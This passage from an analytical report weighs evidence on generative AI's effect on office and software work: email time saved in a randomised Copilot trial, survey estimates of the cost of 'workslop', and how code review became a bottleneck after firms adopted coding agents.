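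AI companies hold far more data on how people use the newest tools, but outsiders see little of it. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

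Logs are much more useful when the tool is assigned at random, because the people without it show what would have happened anyway. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and video meeting programs. It could summarise email chains, draft replies and list what people had agreed in a meeting. The firms joined at different times between September 2023 and October 2024, and the researchers asked each one to keep to the random assignment for six months.

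The table shows average hours per week before the trial and how Copilot changed them. Regular users are those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks.

| Activity | Before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
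| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Time in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The email saving appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial. Unlike the changes in meetings and Word, it was large enough to distinguish from chance. Workers with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved time by leaving more emails unanswered.

The figure of 3.6 hours is an indirect estimate and may be too high. People decide for themselves whether to become regular users, and those who do may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so Dillon and colleagues compared workers who were offered Copilot with workers who weren't. They attributed the entire difference of 1.3 hours to the extra regular users that the offer created. These made up roughly 36% of the workers, and 1.3 ÷ 0.36 is about 3.6. If occasional users also saved time, regular users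 must have saved less than 3.6 hours.

The estimated saving also depends on what counts as time spent on email. The trial measured email sessions, which continue as long as the worker opens another email within 15 minutes. Someone who glances at a message every ten minutes for an hour would count as spending the whole hour on email, even if they were mostly doing something else. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the trial, covered 56 of the firms and counted only the time people spent reading emails. By this measure, workers spent an average of 2.8 hours a week on email. The average saving was 12 minutes a week among everyone offered Copilot and 31 minutes among regular users.

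The narrower measure leaves out writing, which Copilot can also speed up, while the wider one includes other work done between messages, so the real saving is probably somewhere in between. Part of the benefit may be that people dealt with their email in fewer, longer stretches. This would also explain why regular users gained about four hours free from email, almost the same amount as they saved on email. Adding the two figures together would count most of the same hours twice.

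Workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else, but the only change Dillon and colleagues found there was that workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to join late or leave early. They think email time fell because people can change how they handle an inbox on their own, whereas shortening a meeting needs everyone to agree. The change in meetings fits this explanation, because workers can join late or leave early without asking anyone.

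### What the Copilot trial could not see

Firms could buy at most 300 licences at the time, so the median worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot. Dillon et al. found no significant differences in Copilot's effects between workers who had more such colleagues and those who had fewer. But even in the group with more, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

So the trial mostly shows what happens when one person gets an AI assistant and everyone else keeps writing as before. This is the best situation for the person with the assistant, who can summarise other people's emails without receiving longer ones.

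More licences alone would not have fixed this, because the trial compared workers at the same firm. Suppose Copilot saves each user 80 minutes a week, but the longer emails they send add 60 minutes of work for everyone at the firm, with or without Copilot. The difference between the two groups would still be 80 minutes, but Copilot users would save only 20 minutes overall and their colleagues would lose 60. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give AI to some whole teams or firms and not to others.

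The trial is also getting old, since it tested Copilot in its first year and the product has changed a great deal since then. Three of the trial's four authors worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Random assignment makes it harder for this financial interest to shape the results, but a company can still choose which results to stress.

### Data that seem to show email doubling

A much-quoted report from March 2026 seemed to show the opposite. ActivTrak, which sells software that records how employees use their computers, compared the activity of 10,584 people at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (ActivTrak, 2026) reports that time spent on email rose 104% and time spent on chat and messaging rose 145%. Every category of work that ActivTrak measured went up, by between 27% and 346%. Fortune (2026) quotes the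 report's conclusion: "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads."

The data are ambiguous, mainly because ActivTrak reports no comparison group for email or chat. People may start using AI when they get a new job, a bigger project or a promotion, all of which would bring more email anyway. Without data on similar people who did not start using AI, we can't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of AI. ActivTrak does compare AI users with others on focused time, which fell by 9% among users and hardly changed among the rest. But people chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

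The increases are also hard to fit into a working day. If someone worked eight hours and every part of their work grew by at least 27%, they would now work more than ten hours. But ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) shows that the average workday shrank by 2% between 2023 and 2025, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and the workday figure comes from more than 163,000 employees, while the increases come from the smaller group that ActivTrak followed before and after. Still, a rise in every category at once could mean that the software recorded more of these people's work in the second period, for example because some had only recently joined.

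ActivTrak's release doesn't give the number of minutes of email that the 104% represents. The largest group of employees, 57%, spends less than 1% of its working hours in AI tools, or about five minutes a day. Five minutes with a chatbot seems unlikely to double the time someone spends on email.

ActivTrak also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells the kind of measurement that it says most companies lack. Email may still have grown. If many people in a company start sending more AI-assisted messages at around the same time, each of them will receive more, and the Copilot trial could not detect that increase. The data don't rule this out, but they can't show how large the effect is or whether AI caused it.

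### Where the saved time goes

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months in 2025 studying how AI changed work at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed people at work two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. The researchers describe their findings in a *Harvard Business Review* article, which the American Association for Physician Leadership also published as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

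People mostly used the time they saved to take on more work. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded that "you don't work less." Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Workers also did things they would have put off or paid someone else to do. Many kept several tasks going at once, such as writing code while an AI system produced another version. They also sent requests to AI during lunch or just before leaving their desks, so the working day had fewer breaks.

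Some of this is a gain for the employer. Ranganathan and Ye note that workers took on tasks that might otherwise have justified hiring someone. But this also made more work for engineers, who spent more time reviewing and correcting code that colleagues had written with AI, and finished pull requests that others had left incomplete. Much of this help took place in chat messages or short conversations at someone's desk. A company that looked only at formal code reviews would miss some of the time engineers spent helping, but would count all of the product manager's new code as extra output.

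The study doesn't show how common any of this is. It covers one company in an industry where people are unusually keen on AI, has no comparison group and doesn't measure how many hours people gained or lost. Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for Berkeley's business school, that the researchers noticed the pattern while observing and had not set out to test whether AI increases work. Ye was most surprised that people described momentum and new abilities while using AI, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Survey respondents might therefore answer differently depending on whether the questions are about using AI or about their work as a whole.

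In the Copilot trial, by contrast, workers did not produce noticeably more documents or take on new responsibilities. The results may differ because the trial took place earlier, when the tools could do less. They may also differ because almost everyone at the technology company could use AI, so people there saw colleagues doing more and came to expect it of each other.

### What to enter for the author's saving

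The Copilot trial is the best starting point for everyday office work. A firm that buys a tool for everyone should use the average saving across everyone, because it also pays for the people who hardly use it. For a team of eight, an average of 1.3 hours each comes to about ten hours a week saved on email. The figure for regular users would give 29 hours. Even ten hours is too high if the session measure exaggerates the saving, and it assumes that colleagues don't start sending longer messages. It also includes time saved on reading, so the team shouldn't count that again when it estimates the effect on readers.

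No published figure for the time AI saves on coding is a safe substitute for a team's own measurement. The first METR trial tested tools that few people still use, and the second probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. A team can run a small trial if its members are willing to do some work without AI. They would list their tasks in advance, flip a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, and record all the time they spend on it. If nobody will work without AI, the team can still compare two AI tools to learn which saves more time, but not how much either saves.

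Teams that have only people's own estimates of the time saved, as many will, should check whether their decision changes across a range of values that includes zero. Suppose the report with eight readers would have taken its author six hours by hand. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their savings by 39% of the time a task takes without AI, which would be 140 minutes on this report. An author who made the same mistake could believe they had saved 120 minutes when they had lost 20. METR's figure shows how far off a sincere estimate can be, but it is not a correction that applies to everyone.

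The team should also avoid counting the same hour twice. If a product manager saves an hour on a document and spends it writing code, the firm gets the code instead of a free hour. The team should count the hour saved under the document and assess the code separately. If nobody would have written the code without AI, it saved its author no time. If it takes the product manager an hour to write and an engineer 40 minutes to review and repair, it has to be worth at least 100 minutes of their time.

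## Measure the time readers lose to poor AI-generated work

Researchers have less evidence about readers than about authors, and most of it comes from surveys in which people report how much poor AI-generated work they receive and how long they spend on it. According to the best-known of these surveys, workslop (polished but unhelpful AI-generated work) costs a firm of 10,000 people an estimated $9 million a year.

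### The BetterUp and Stanford survey

In August and September 2025, BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time U.S. desk workers. The researchers described workslop to respondents without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*.

BetterUp reports that 40% of respondents had received poor AI-generated work in the past month. On average, they estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received and that each incident took them 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with.

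After receiving poor AI-generated work, about half of the recipients saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable, 42% saw them as less trustworthy, and 32% did not want to work with them again. This can lead to more lost time later. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed another 1,534. One respondent said that after receiving such work, they would "be on guard for any future work" from the same person.

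Some of the lost trust may be a reaction to AI rather than to bad work. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the report's quality. The chance of earning their trust was 68% for employees who had not used AI and 24% for those who had.

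### Where the $9 million comes from

The researchers used the time respondents said they had lost and their average salary to estimate that workslop costs $186 a month for each affected employee. For a firm of 10,000 people, of whom 40% are affected, this gives

$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 40% = $8.9 million a year.

BetterUp's own total is "over $9 million". Rounding probably explains the difference, because a share of 40.4% would bring the total to just over $9 million. In some of its material, BetterUp describes the $186 as a cost "per employee" without adding that it applies only to those affected. A manager who multiplied it by the whole workforce would get $22.3 million.

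The calculation treats every minute a recipient spends on workslop as lost. But recipients would also have spent time on the same report if a colleague had written it without AI. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told Jacobs, a journalist, that each incident took about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. BetterUp confirms the figure in *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, which describes the time spent as "about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves". If only those 20 of the 116 minutes count, the cost is

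$8.9 million × 20 ÷ 116 = $1.5 million a year,

or about $150 per employee instead of $890. The same BetterUp page gives a slightly shorter average of 1 hour and 51 minutes, from 1,004 respondents, which would make the total $1.6 million.

It isn't entirely clear what the 20 minutes measure. Liebscher seems to compare the time recipients spent with the time they would have spent on a version written without AI. If so, the firm should also count the time the sender saved. A sender who saves an hour but takes up an extra 20 minutes of one colleague's time has still saved the firm 40 minutes. BetterUp's sentence could also mean that recipients spent 20 minutes longer on the work than the sender would have needed to do it properly. In that case, the 20 minutes already reflect the time the sender saved, and $1.5 million is closer to the firm's net loss. Under either reading, respondents had to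 guess how much time a version that didn't exist would have taken.

*Workslop*, an academic preprint, reports that 38% of its 962 respondents had received workslop and spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Averaged over all workers, this is 1.3 hours a month, or about 18 minutes a week. Workers who were offered Copilot in the Microsoft trial saved 1.3 hours a week on email, more than four times as much. If we count only the extra 20 minutes per incident, the average worker loses about three minutes a week to workslop. The comparison is rough because the Copilot trial took place at other firms and mostly at an earlier time. But the time lost to workslop would have to be several times higher than the survey's figures to cancel even the saving on email.

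BetterUp calls its $9 million estimate "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out staff turnover and damaged relationships. Those costs may be real, but they don't justify counting time that recipients would have spent anyway. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* still gave $9 million a year as the cost of the resulting rework.

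### Why the survey can't settle the cost

Respondents had to remember incidents from the past month and estimate how long each one took. More than half of the recipients said workslop annoyed them, and an irritating document is probably easier to remember than a helpful one.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. If recipients lose 3.4 hours a month and each incident takes nearly two hours, they have fewer than two incidents a month. If those incidents make up 15.4% of the work they receive, they receive only about 11 pieces of work a month. Most office workers receive more than that in a day if emails count. Respondents may have been thinking only of substantial documents, or they may have overestimated the share that was poor.

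Recipients often have to guess whether the sender used AI. In the Microsoft survey, 76 people treated stock phrases or formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the work, and one singled out long dashes. Recipients could therefore count a dull report written without AI as workslop, and might mistake a good report written with AI for human work. Axios points out that employees were producing poor memos and slides long before AI.

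The wording of the question matters too. BetterUp found that 53% of employees admitted that at least some of the work they sent might be workslop. But Axios reports that only 18% of those using AI at work admitted sending AI-generated content that was "unhelpful, low effort or low quality". The two figures cover different groups, but that seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

BetterUp's headline figures leave out useful AI-generated work. If a colleague's AI-assisted summary saves its reader an hour, BetterUp doesn't subtract the value of that hour from its $9 million figure. The figures also leave out sound work that is needlessly long, such as a twenty-page plan that could have been two pages. The survey could therefore overstate the harm from poor work and still miss much of the extra reading that AI causes.

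In a later survey, BetterUp and Stanford questioned nearly 2,300 people in the United States, Canada and Britain between September 2025 and March 2026. BetterUp's *Workslop*, a page for Canadian managers, reports that one in ten said at least half of the AI-generated work they received from colleagues was unhelpful or of low quality. Most of the others presumably found more than half of it acceptable. In Canada, 44% of desk workers had received workslop in the past month. The first survey covered only Americans, so this figure doesn't show that the problem has grown.

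BetterUp sells coaching, and its summary of the survey ends with an advertisement for its platform. The summary recommends building a confident attitude to AI and trust within teams, and says neither "comes from a better AI tool". *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) describes the survey as the latest example of AI research with eye-catching headlines and shaky methods.

### What Glean, Workday and Founder Reports add

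Surveys that other companies published in 2026 also seem to show that poor AI output uses up much of the time AI saves. The table compares Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), Workday (2026) and Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager’s Workload*.

| Survey | Respondents | Main finding | How the publisher earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | 6,000 people who work mostly on computers in the US, Britain and Australia | AI saves 11 hours a week, but making it usable takes 6.4 hours | Sells AI tools that use a company's own data |
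| Workday | 3,200 AI users at companies with revenue of at least $100 million | Fixing and checking AI output takes nearly 40% of the time saved | Sells personnel and finance software with built-in AI |
| Founder Reports | 2,078 US workers | 57% of managers and 38% of staff who manage nobody have fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied too heavily on AI | Earns advertising fees by linking to products |

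The Glean and Workday figures mostly measure the time people spend on their own use of AI. Glean's 6.4 hours include 2.3 hours giving AI the background it needs, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours debugging. The net-gain calculation already subtracts these hours from the author's time savings, so including them in readers' time would count them twice.

Even if every respondent remembered accurately, the net time AI saves could be anywhere between 4.6 and 11 hours a week. The lower figure subtracts the 6.4 hours from the 11, but respondents may already have allowed for the time they spend correcting AI when they estimated how much it saves them. Glean also says that the 6.4 hours are 37% of the time people spend with AI, which implies about 17 hours a week in total. ActivTrak's software recorded only about five minutes a day for the largest group of employees. The samples differ,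 but some of Glean's respondents probably overestimated how much they use AI.

HR Dive gives Workday's exact figure as 37%. People spend that share of the time AI saves on fixing its output, so most of the gain remains. Workday's "rework" also includes the checking that careful authors would do before sharing any draft.

Founder Reports is the only one of the three surveys mainly about other people's work. But it doesn't measure hours, so someone who once corrected a paragraph counts the same as someone who rewrites a report every week. Managers receive work from more people, so a higher percentage of them could be affected even if the work sent to them was no worse. BetterUp found a similar gap, with 54% of managers and 38.5% of other staff receiving workslop. The gap matters because an hour of a manager's time usually costs the firm more. Founder Reports also found that 77% of respondents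 review a colleague's AI-assisted work more carefully than work done without AI. This checking takes time even when the work is fine.

Each company that sells a remedy blames something its own product would fix. BetterUp blames how managers introduce AI, Workday blames "generic tools", and Glean blames missing context. All three may be partly right, but these surveys alone aren't enough for a firm to choose between their explanations.

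### Experiments that observe readers directly

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by timing readers, and one experiment has done so with readers of online news. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared people whose search pages included AI-written answers with people whose pages did not. The AI answers raised the average length of the articles and answers each reader opened by 14%, from 1,710 to 1,953 words in total. The time spent on those pages rose by 20%, from 409 to 490 seconds. Readers also spent 6% more time on articles, so the answers added to their reading instead of replacing it.

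These people chose to read the news, and the extra 81 seconds may have been worthwhile. At work, people often have to read what colleagues send them. The experiment shows that a short AI text doesn't necessarily save reading time, but it can't show how much time readers lose to AI-assisted reports.

A different experiment suggests that some AI-written text needs less repair than human writing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited the abstracts of scientific papers. When they did not know whether a person or an AI system had written an abstract, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written ones. They also rated these as more readable, with an average of 73 points compared with 68.

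That is evidence that AI-generated text doesn't always create work for the next person. But the experiment counted edits rather than minutes, and fewer edits could mean that the text was better or that its mistakes were harder to see. An abstract is also much easier to check than a plan that depends on what eight departments have agreed.

A firm could run a more relevant experiment on its own documents. Staff would answer a set of real requests twice, once with AI and once without. Colleagues would each receive one version at random and use it to make a decision or answer a few factual questions. The firm would record how long they took, including time spent asking the author for clarification, and how often they were right. Unlike the surveys, this would also count AI-assisted documents that saved readers time.

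### Why people send work they have not checked

Many employees use AI because their employer wants them to. In BetterUp's survey, 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without explaining how or why. The preprint on the survey reports that people were more likely to send workslop if their organisation encouraged AI use, if they had little control over how they used it, or if they did not feel safe speaking up at work. One Microsoft employee told Choudhuri and colleagues that everyone "just dumps their work into" an AI system, and "I do too, because they tell me to". If managers set targets for how often people use AI, employees can generate unnecessary reports to help meet them.

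Standards are often unclear as well. In the Founder Reports survey, 44% of respondents said their company had no clear AI policy or that they did not know whether it had one. Someone who has never seen an example of acceptable AI-assisted work may think a polished draft is finished. In the preprint, people with high trust in AI were more likely to send workslop, so some senders probably believe they are being helpful.

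Jeffrey Hancock, who leads the Stanford lab, says in Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* that checking a draft takes effort, while sending it unchecked has almost no immediate downside for the sender. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured how long people spent on AI-written cover letters before applying for jobs online. Of those with below-average writing skills, 68% averaged less than a minute between requesting a letter and submitting the application, compared with 51% of the better writers. Only about 5% of applications came five minutes or more after the AI system produced the draft.

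Sending poor work does hurt senders later if half of the recipients think less of them. But colleagues may keep their opinion to themselves, and a sender who never hears it has no reason to change. People who use AI carefully also suffer if colleagues distrust any work that involved AI, as in the experiments with supervisors.

*Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) concludes that workslop is a failure of management rather than technology. The evidence is plausible but indirect. BetterUp reports that trust within a team "reduces workslop by 61%", but a survey can't show that building trust would have this effect. People may trust their colleagues more because those colleagues already send them good work.

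### Whether better models will solve the problem

AI systems were much weaker when the original survey took place, so some of the work that annoyed its respondents would probably be better today. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

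This is a large improvement in about a year, and it should reduce workslop caused by wrong figures, poor structure or unfinished analysis. Microsoft employees complained to Choudhuri and colleagues about broken links and untested assumptions, which a better AI system can often find before anyone else sees the draft. But Fable 5.2 still falls short of a professional on most of the projects, so an author who forwards everything unchecked will sometimes send poor work.

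The index measures the quality of finished projects that already had written instructions. In an office, the author may leave out the most important information. The researchers who coined the word "workslop" describe some of it as "missing crucial context about the project at hand" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *The hidden work of making AI usable*, Glean gives the example of an AI tool that finds several sales forecasts but can't identify the final one. Access to more company documents may solve this if someone has written down which forecast to use. If only two people from a meeting remember the decision, even a perfect model couldn't identify the right forecast without their help.

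Excess length is largely the author's choice. An author who wants to look thorough can use a better model to write a good twenty-page plan when a two-page note would do. A better model also can't ensure that the author understands the plan. If a colleague asks why the plan excludes a supplier and the author doesn't know, the colleague has to work out the reason alone or ask an AI system.

Better models could also lead people to send more documents. Suppose colleagues send a team 100 documents a month, of which 15 are workslop. If a new model reduces that share to 5%, but the team now receives 300 documents, it still has 15 to repair. It also has 285 sound documents to read instead of 85. The team benefits only if the additional 200 are useful enough to justify the time spent reading them.

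People may also check less as AI improves. Glean found that 82% of heavy AI users admitted to at least one behaviour it classes as careless, compared with 50% of light users. These behaviours include sending work they could not explain, but also using unapproved tools, which doesn't necessarily waste readers' time. Heavy users have more opportunities for all of these behaviours, so the difference is only weak evidence that better tools make people careless.

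Complaints have continued with newer models. Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* that Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, warned in September 2026 that unreviewed AI output was landing on coworkers. In the Microsoft study, published the same month, 187 people, or 19% of those who answered an open question about good and bad uses of AI, described senders shifting work onto their readers. Nobody had asked them specifically about this, so the share who had experienced it may well be higher. But without a survey that repeats the same questions over time, we can't tell whether workslop has become more or less common.

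A team can find out how much a better model would help by collecting the AI-generated documents that readers had to repair last month and noting whether each one's main fault was an error, missing context, unnecessary length or an author who could not explain the work. It could then give the original requests to a newer model and ask the same readers to judge the results. If most of the faults were errors and the new drafts no longer contain them, a better model is probably worth paying for. If readers still have to ask for context, such as which forecast is final, authors need to supply it before they send the document.

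## Measure the load on reviewers: evidence from software teams

Software teams have the most detailed evidence of what happens after an author finishes a draft. Their tools record who submitted, commented on, approved and released each change to a shared program, and when. Hardly anyone records who skims, prints or discusses a supplier plan.

The records also cover a lot of AI-assisted work. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, reported that coding agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

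But the records measure waiting time better than effort. Suppose a developer opens a pull request at 9 a.m. on Monday. A reviewer makes the first comment at 2 p.m. on Tuesday and approves a corrected version at 11 a.m. on Wednesday. The record shows a 29-hour wait for the first comment and another 21 hours until approval, but the reviewer may have spent only 40 minutes on the review. Those 40 minutes are the review load, and researchers usually have to estimate them.

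The records miss the informal help that the Berkeley researchers observed. Some projects have also stopped accepting pull requests, and *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* notes that such a project disappears from every later sample of pull requests. If the most overloaded projects stop first, data from the remaining ones will understate the problem.

### What happened when 700 firms adopted AI

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include calendar entries, code changes and tasks in Jira, a program that teams use to list tasks and mark them as resolved when finished.

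Because firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare those that already had it with those that didn't. Suppose one firm starts using coding agents in June and another waits until December. In between, the first firm's code output grows by 40% and the second firm's by 10%. If output would have grown equally fast at both firms without agents, the agents account for the 30-percentage-point difference. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Chen and Stratton applied it across all the firms and adoption dates.

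The method fails if firms adopt AI just when their output is about to change for another reason, such as a big new product. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts AI depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which plausibly has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

They studied both coding assistants, which only suggest code while a developer works, and coding agents. The table shows how output changed after firms adopted either kind of tool. Its last column comes from a newer version of the paper, dated 14 November 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes that version in detail.

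| Measure | Assistants (August version) | Agents (August version) | Agents (November version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved Jira tasks | No clear change | No clear change | +14%, borderline |

In the August version, the increases in code and pull requests were distinguishable from chance under agents but not under assistants. All these figures are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so the effect on regular users was probably larger.

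Pass-through is the share of a gain at one step that appears in finished output. The August data rule out an increase in resolved tasks of more than 12%, so at most 40% of the 30% gain in code passed through. One possible explanation is that teams resolved the same number of tasks but each task had become bigger. Chen and Stratton checked this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

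The paper attracted headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). That overstated even the August version, which found no clear increase but didn't rule one out. The November version uses data up to August 2026, from 655 firms and 445 million work events. It estimates a 13.7% increase in resolved tasks, slightly above the ceiling that the earlier data implied. Agents may have improved in those five months, or the change in the sample may have moved the estimate. Pass-through from code to finished tasks is still only about 31%.

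### How review becomes the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the low pass-through of agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revisions. The French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports August figures of a 49% increase in review time and nearly twice as many requests for revisions. Woodruff reports that in the November version, the time from submission to approval rose 56% and comments per change rose 39%.

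In their model of software production, AI changes both how much code developers submit and how good it is. To see why both matter, suppose developers submit 100 pull requests a week, and each takes an hour to review. One in eight needs corrections and a second hour of review. Reviewers need 112.5 hours a week, exactly the time they have available.

Agents then increase submissions to 123 pull requests a week. If the quality of submissions stays the same, reviewers still finish 100, and the backlog grows by 23 a week. If the share that needs corrections also doubles to one in four, each pull request takes 1.25 hours to review on average, and reviewers finish only 90. The team then completes 10% less than before, even though it writes 23% more. Reviewing all 123 would take 154 hours a week, 37% more than before.

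Firms seem to have responded by doing more reviewing. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate a 43% increase in labour spent on reviewing and a 23% fall in labour spent on coding. If these percentages apply to hours, an engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 5 reviewing now spends about 15.5 coding and 7 reviewing, which is over two hours less in total. But an engineer who used to spend 15 hours coding and 10 reviewing now spends almost an hour more on the two together. The total stays the same for an engineer who used to spend about a third of this time reviewing.

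On these estimates, the extra review load offset much of the gain from agents but probably didn't cancel it at the typical firm. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew a claim made days earlier that most teams respond to a flood of code by approving it without much thought. Woodruff still cautions that firms that pay to analyse their engineering work may be more disciplined than others, and that bug report counts are a poor guide to serious failures.

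Labour per pull request also rose much less than delay. Review labour rose 43% while the number of pull requests rose 36%, so each pull request takes only about 6% more labour. But according to Woodruff, each one waits 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself takes 59% longer from start to finish. Most of the added delay is therefore probably time when nobody is reading the code, for example because the reviewer is busy with other changes or the author is still making corrections. As in the earlier queueing example, a modest increase in work can greatly lengthen the wait when people have little free time.

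Chen and Stratton found this bottleneck for agents but not for assistants. One likely reason is that developers read an assistant's suggestions before accepting them, whereas an agent can produce hundreds of lines that its user has barely looked at. The reviewer is then the first person to read the code carefully. A team could ask developers to read an agent's code before submitting it, but that would reduce the time they save by using the agent.

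The November version also includes a projection of how software output depends on the pace of review. Output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. A five-year projection from a model is very uncertain. Still, the gap is large enough that firms will look for ways to shorten reviews, and Woodruff worries that some will only make them look shorter.

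### From lines of code to finished releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It combines public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on which AI tools they used.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because, by 2025, many developers who didn't appear to use AI were probably using it privately and would have made a poor comparison group. The two developers in each pair had to be about equally active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI.

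They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, the first, suggests code as the developer types. Second-generation agents work alongside the developer, who watches and approves their changes. Third-generation agents work alone on a task and return a finished pull request. The table shows how much developers produced after adopting all three, where 1 is the level without AI. The last column divides the gain in releases by the gain at each stage. A release is a version of the program that its developers publish for others to use.

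| Stage | Output with AI (without AI = 1) | Share of the gain that reaches releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 2% |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 10% |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 | 17% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 60% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 100% |

With each generation of AI coding tools, lines of code increased the most and releases the least. Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

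Demirer and colleagues explain this with what economists call weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as checking the code or deciding what belongs in a release. If neither can easily replace the other, more code is of little use without more human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. This is low, close to the value of zero that would mean the two must be combined in fixed proportions.

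With this value, their formula for how a gain at one stage affects the next becomes

output of the next stage = 1 ÷ ∛(*θ* ÷ *A*³ + 1 − *θ*),

where the output was 1 before AI, *A* is how many times as much work now arrives from the stage before, and *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on that work rather than on human effort. Suppose *θ* is one half. If twice as much code arrives, the next stage produces 1 ÷ ∛(0.0625 + 0.5) = 1.21 times as much as before. One stage later, the gain has shrunk from 21% to 9%. Even if the amount of code were unlimited, the next stage would produce only 1.26 times as much.

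An AI tool therefore has more effect at a late stage. In this example, an unlimited supply of code raises the output of the next stage by 26%. A tool that directly increased that stage's output by 30% would do more, although it would look much less impressive in a demonstration.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same amount of work at every later stage. Chen and Stratton's results suggest that firms instead move people from coding to review, which should preserve more of the gain. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that the researchers also expect AI to relieve the bottlenecks as it improves.

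The study is weaker evidence about reviewers in particular. By far the biggest drop in the table, from 17.3 to 3.9, is between lines of code and files changed, before anyone else sees the work. AI systems often write more lines than a person would for the same purpose, so much of the first figure may never have been a real gain. The later stages are also hard to interpret. A developer who gets twice as much done on one project is still working on one project, and a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with two. Human bottlenecks may explain a good part of the pattern, but the project and release counts would rise more slowly than pull requests even if reviewers approved everything immediately.

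Demirer and colleagues also looked at finished programs in four online marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps during their first three months has not. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users need longer to find the good ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

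### Who does the reviewing

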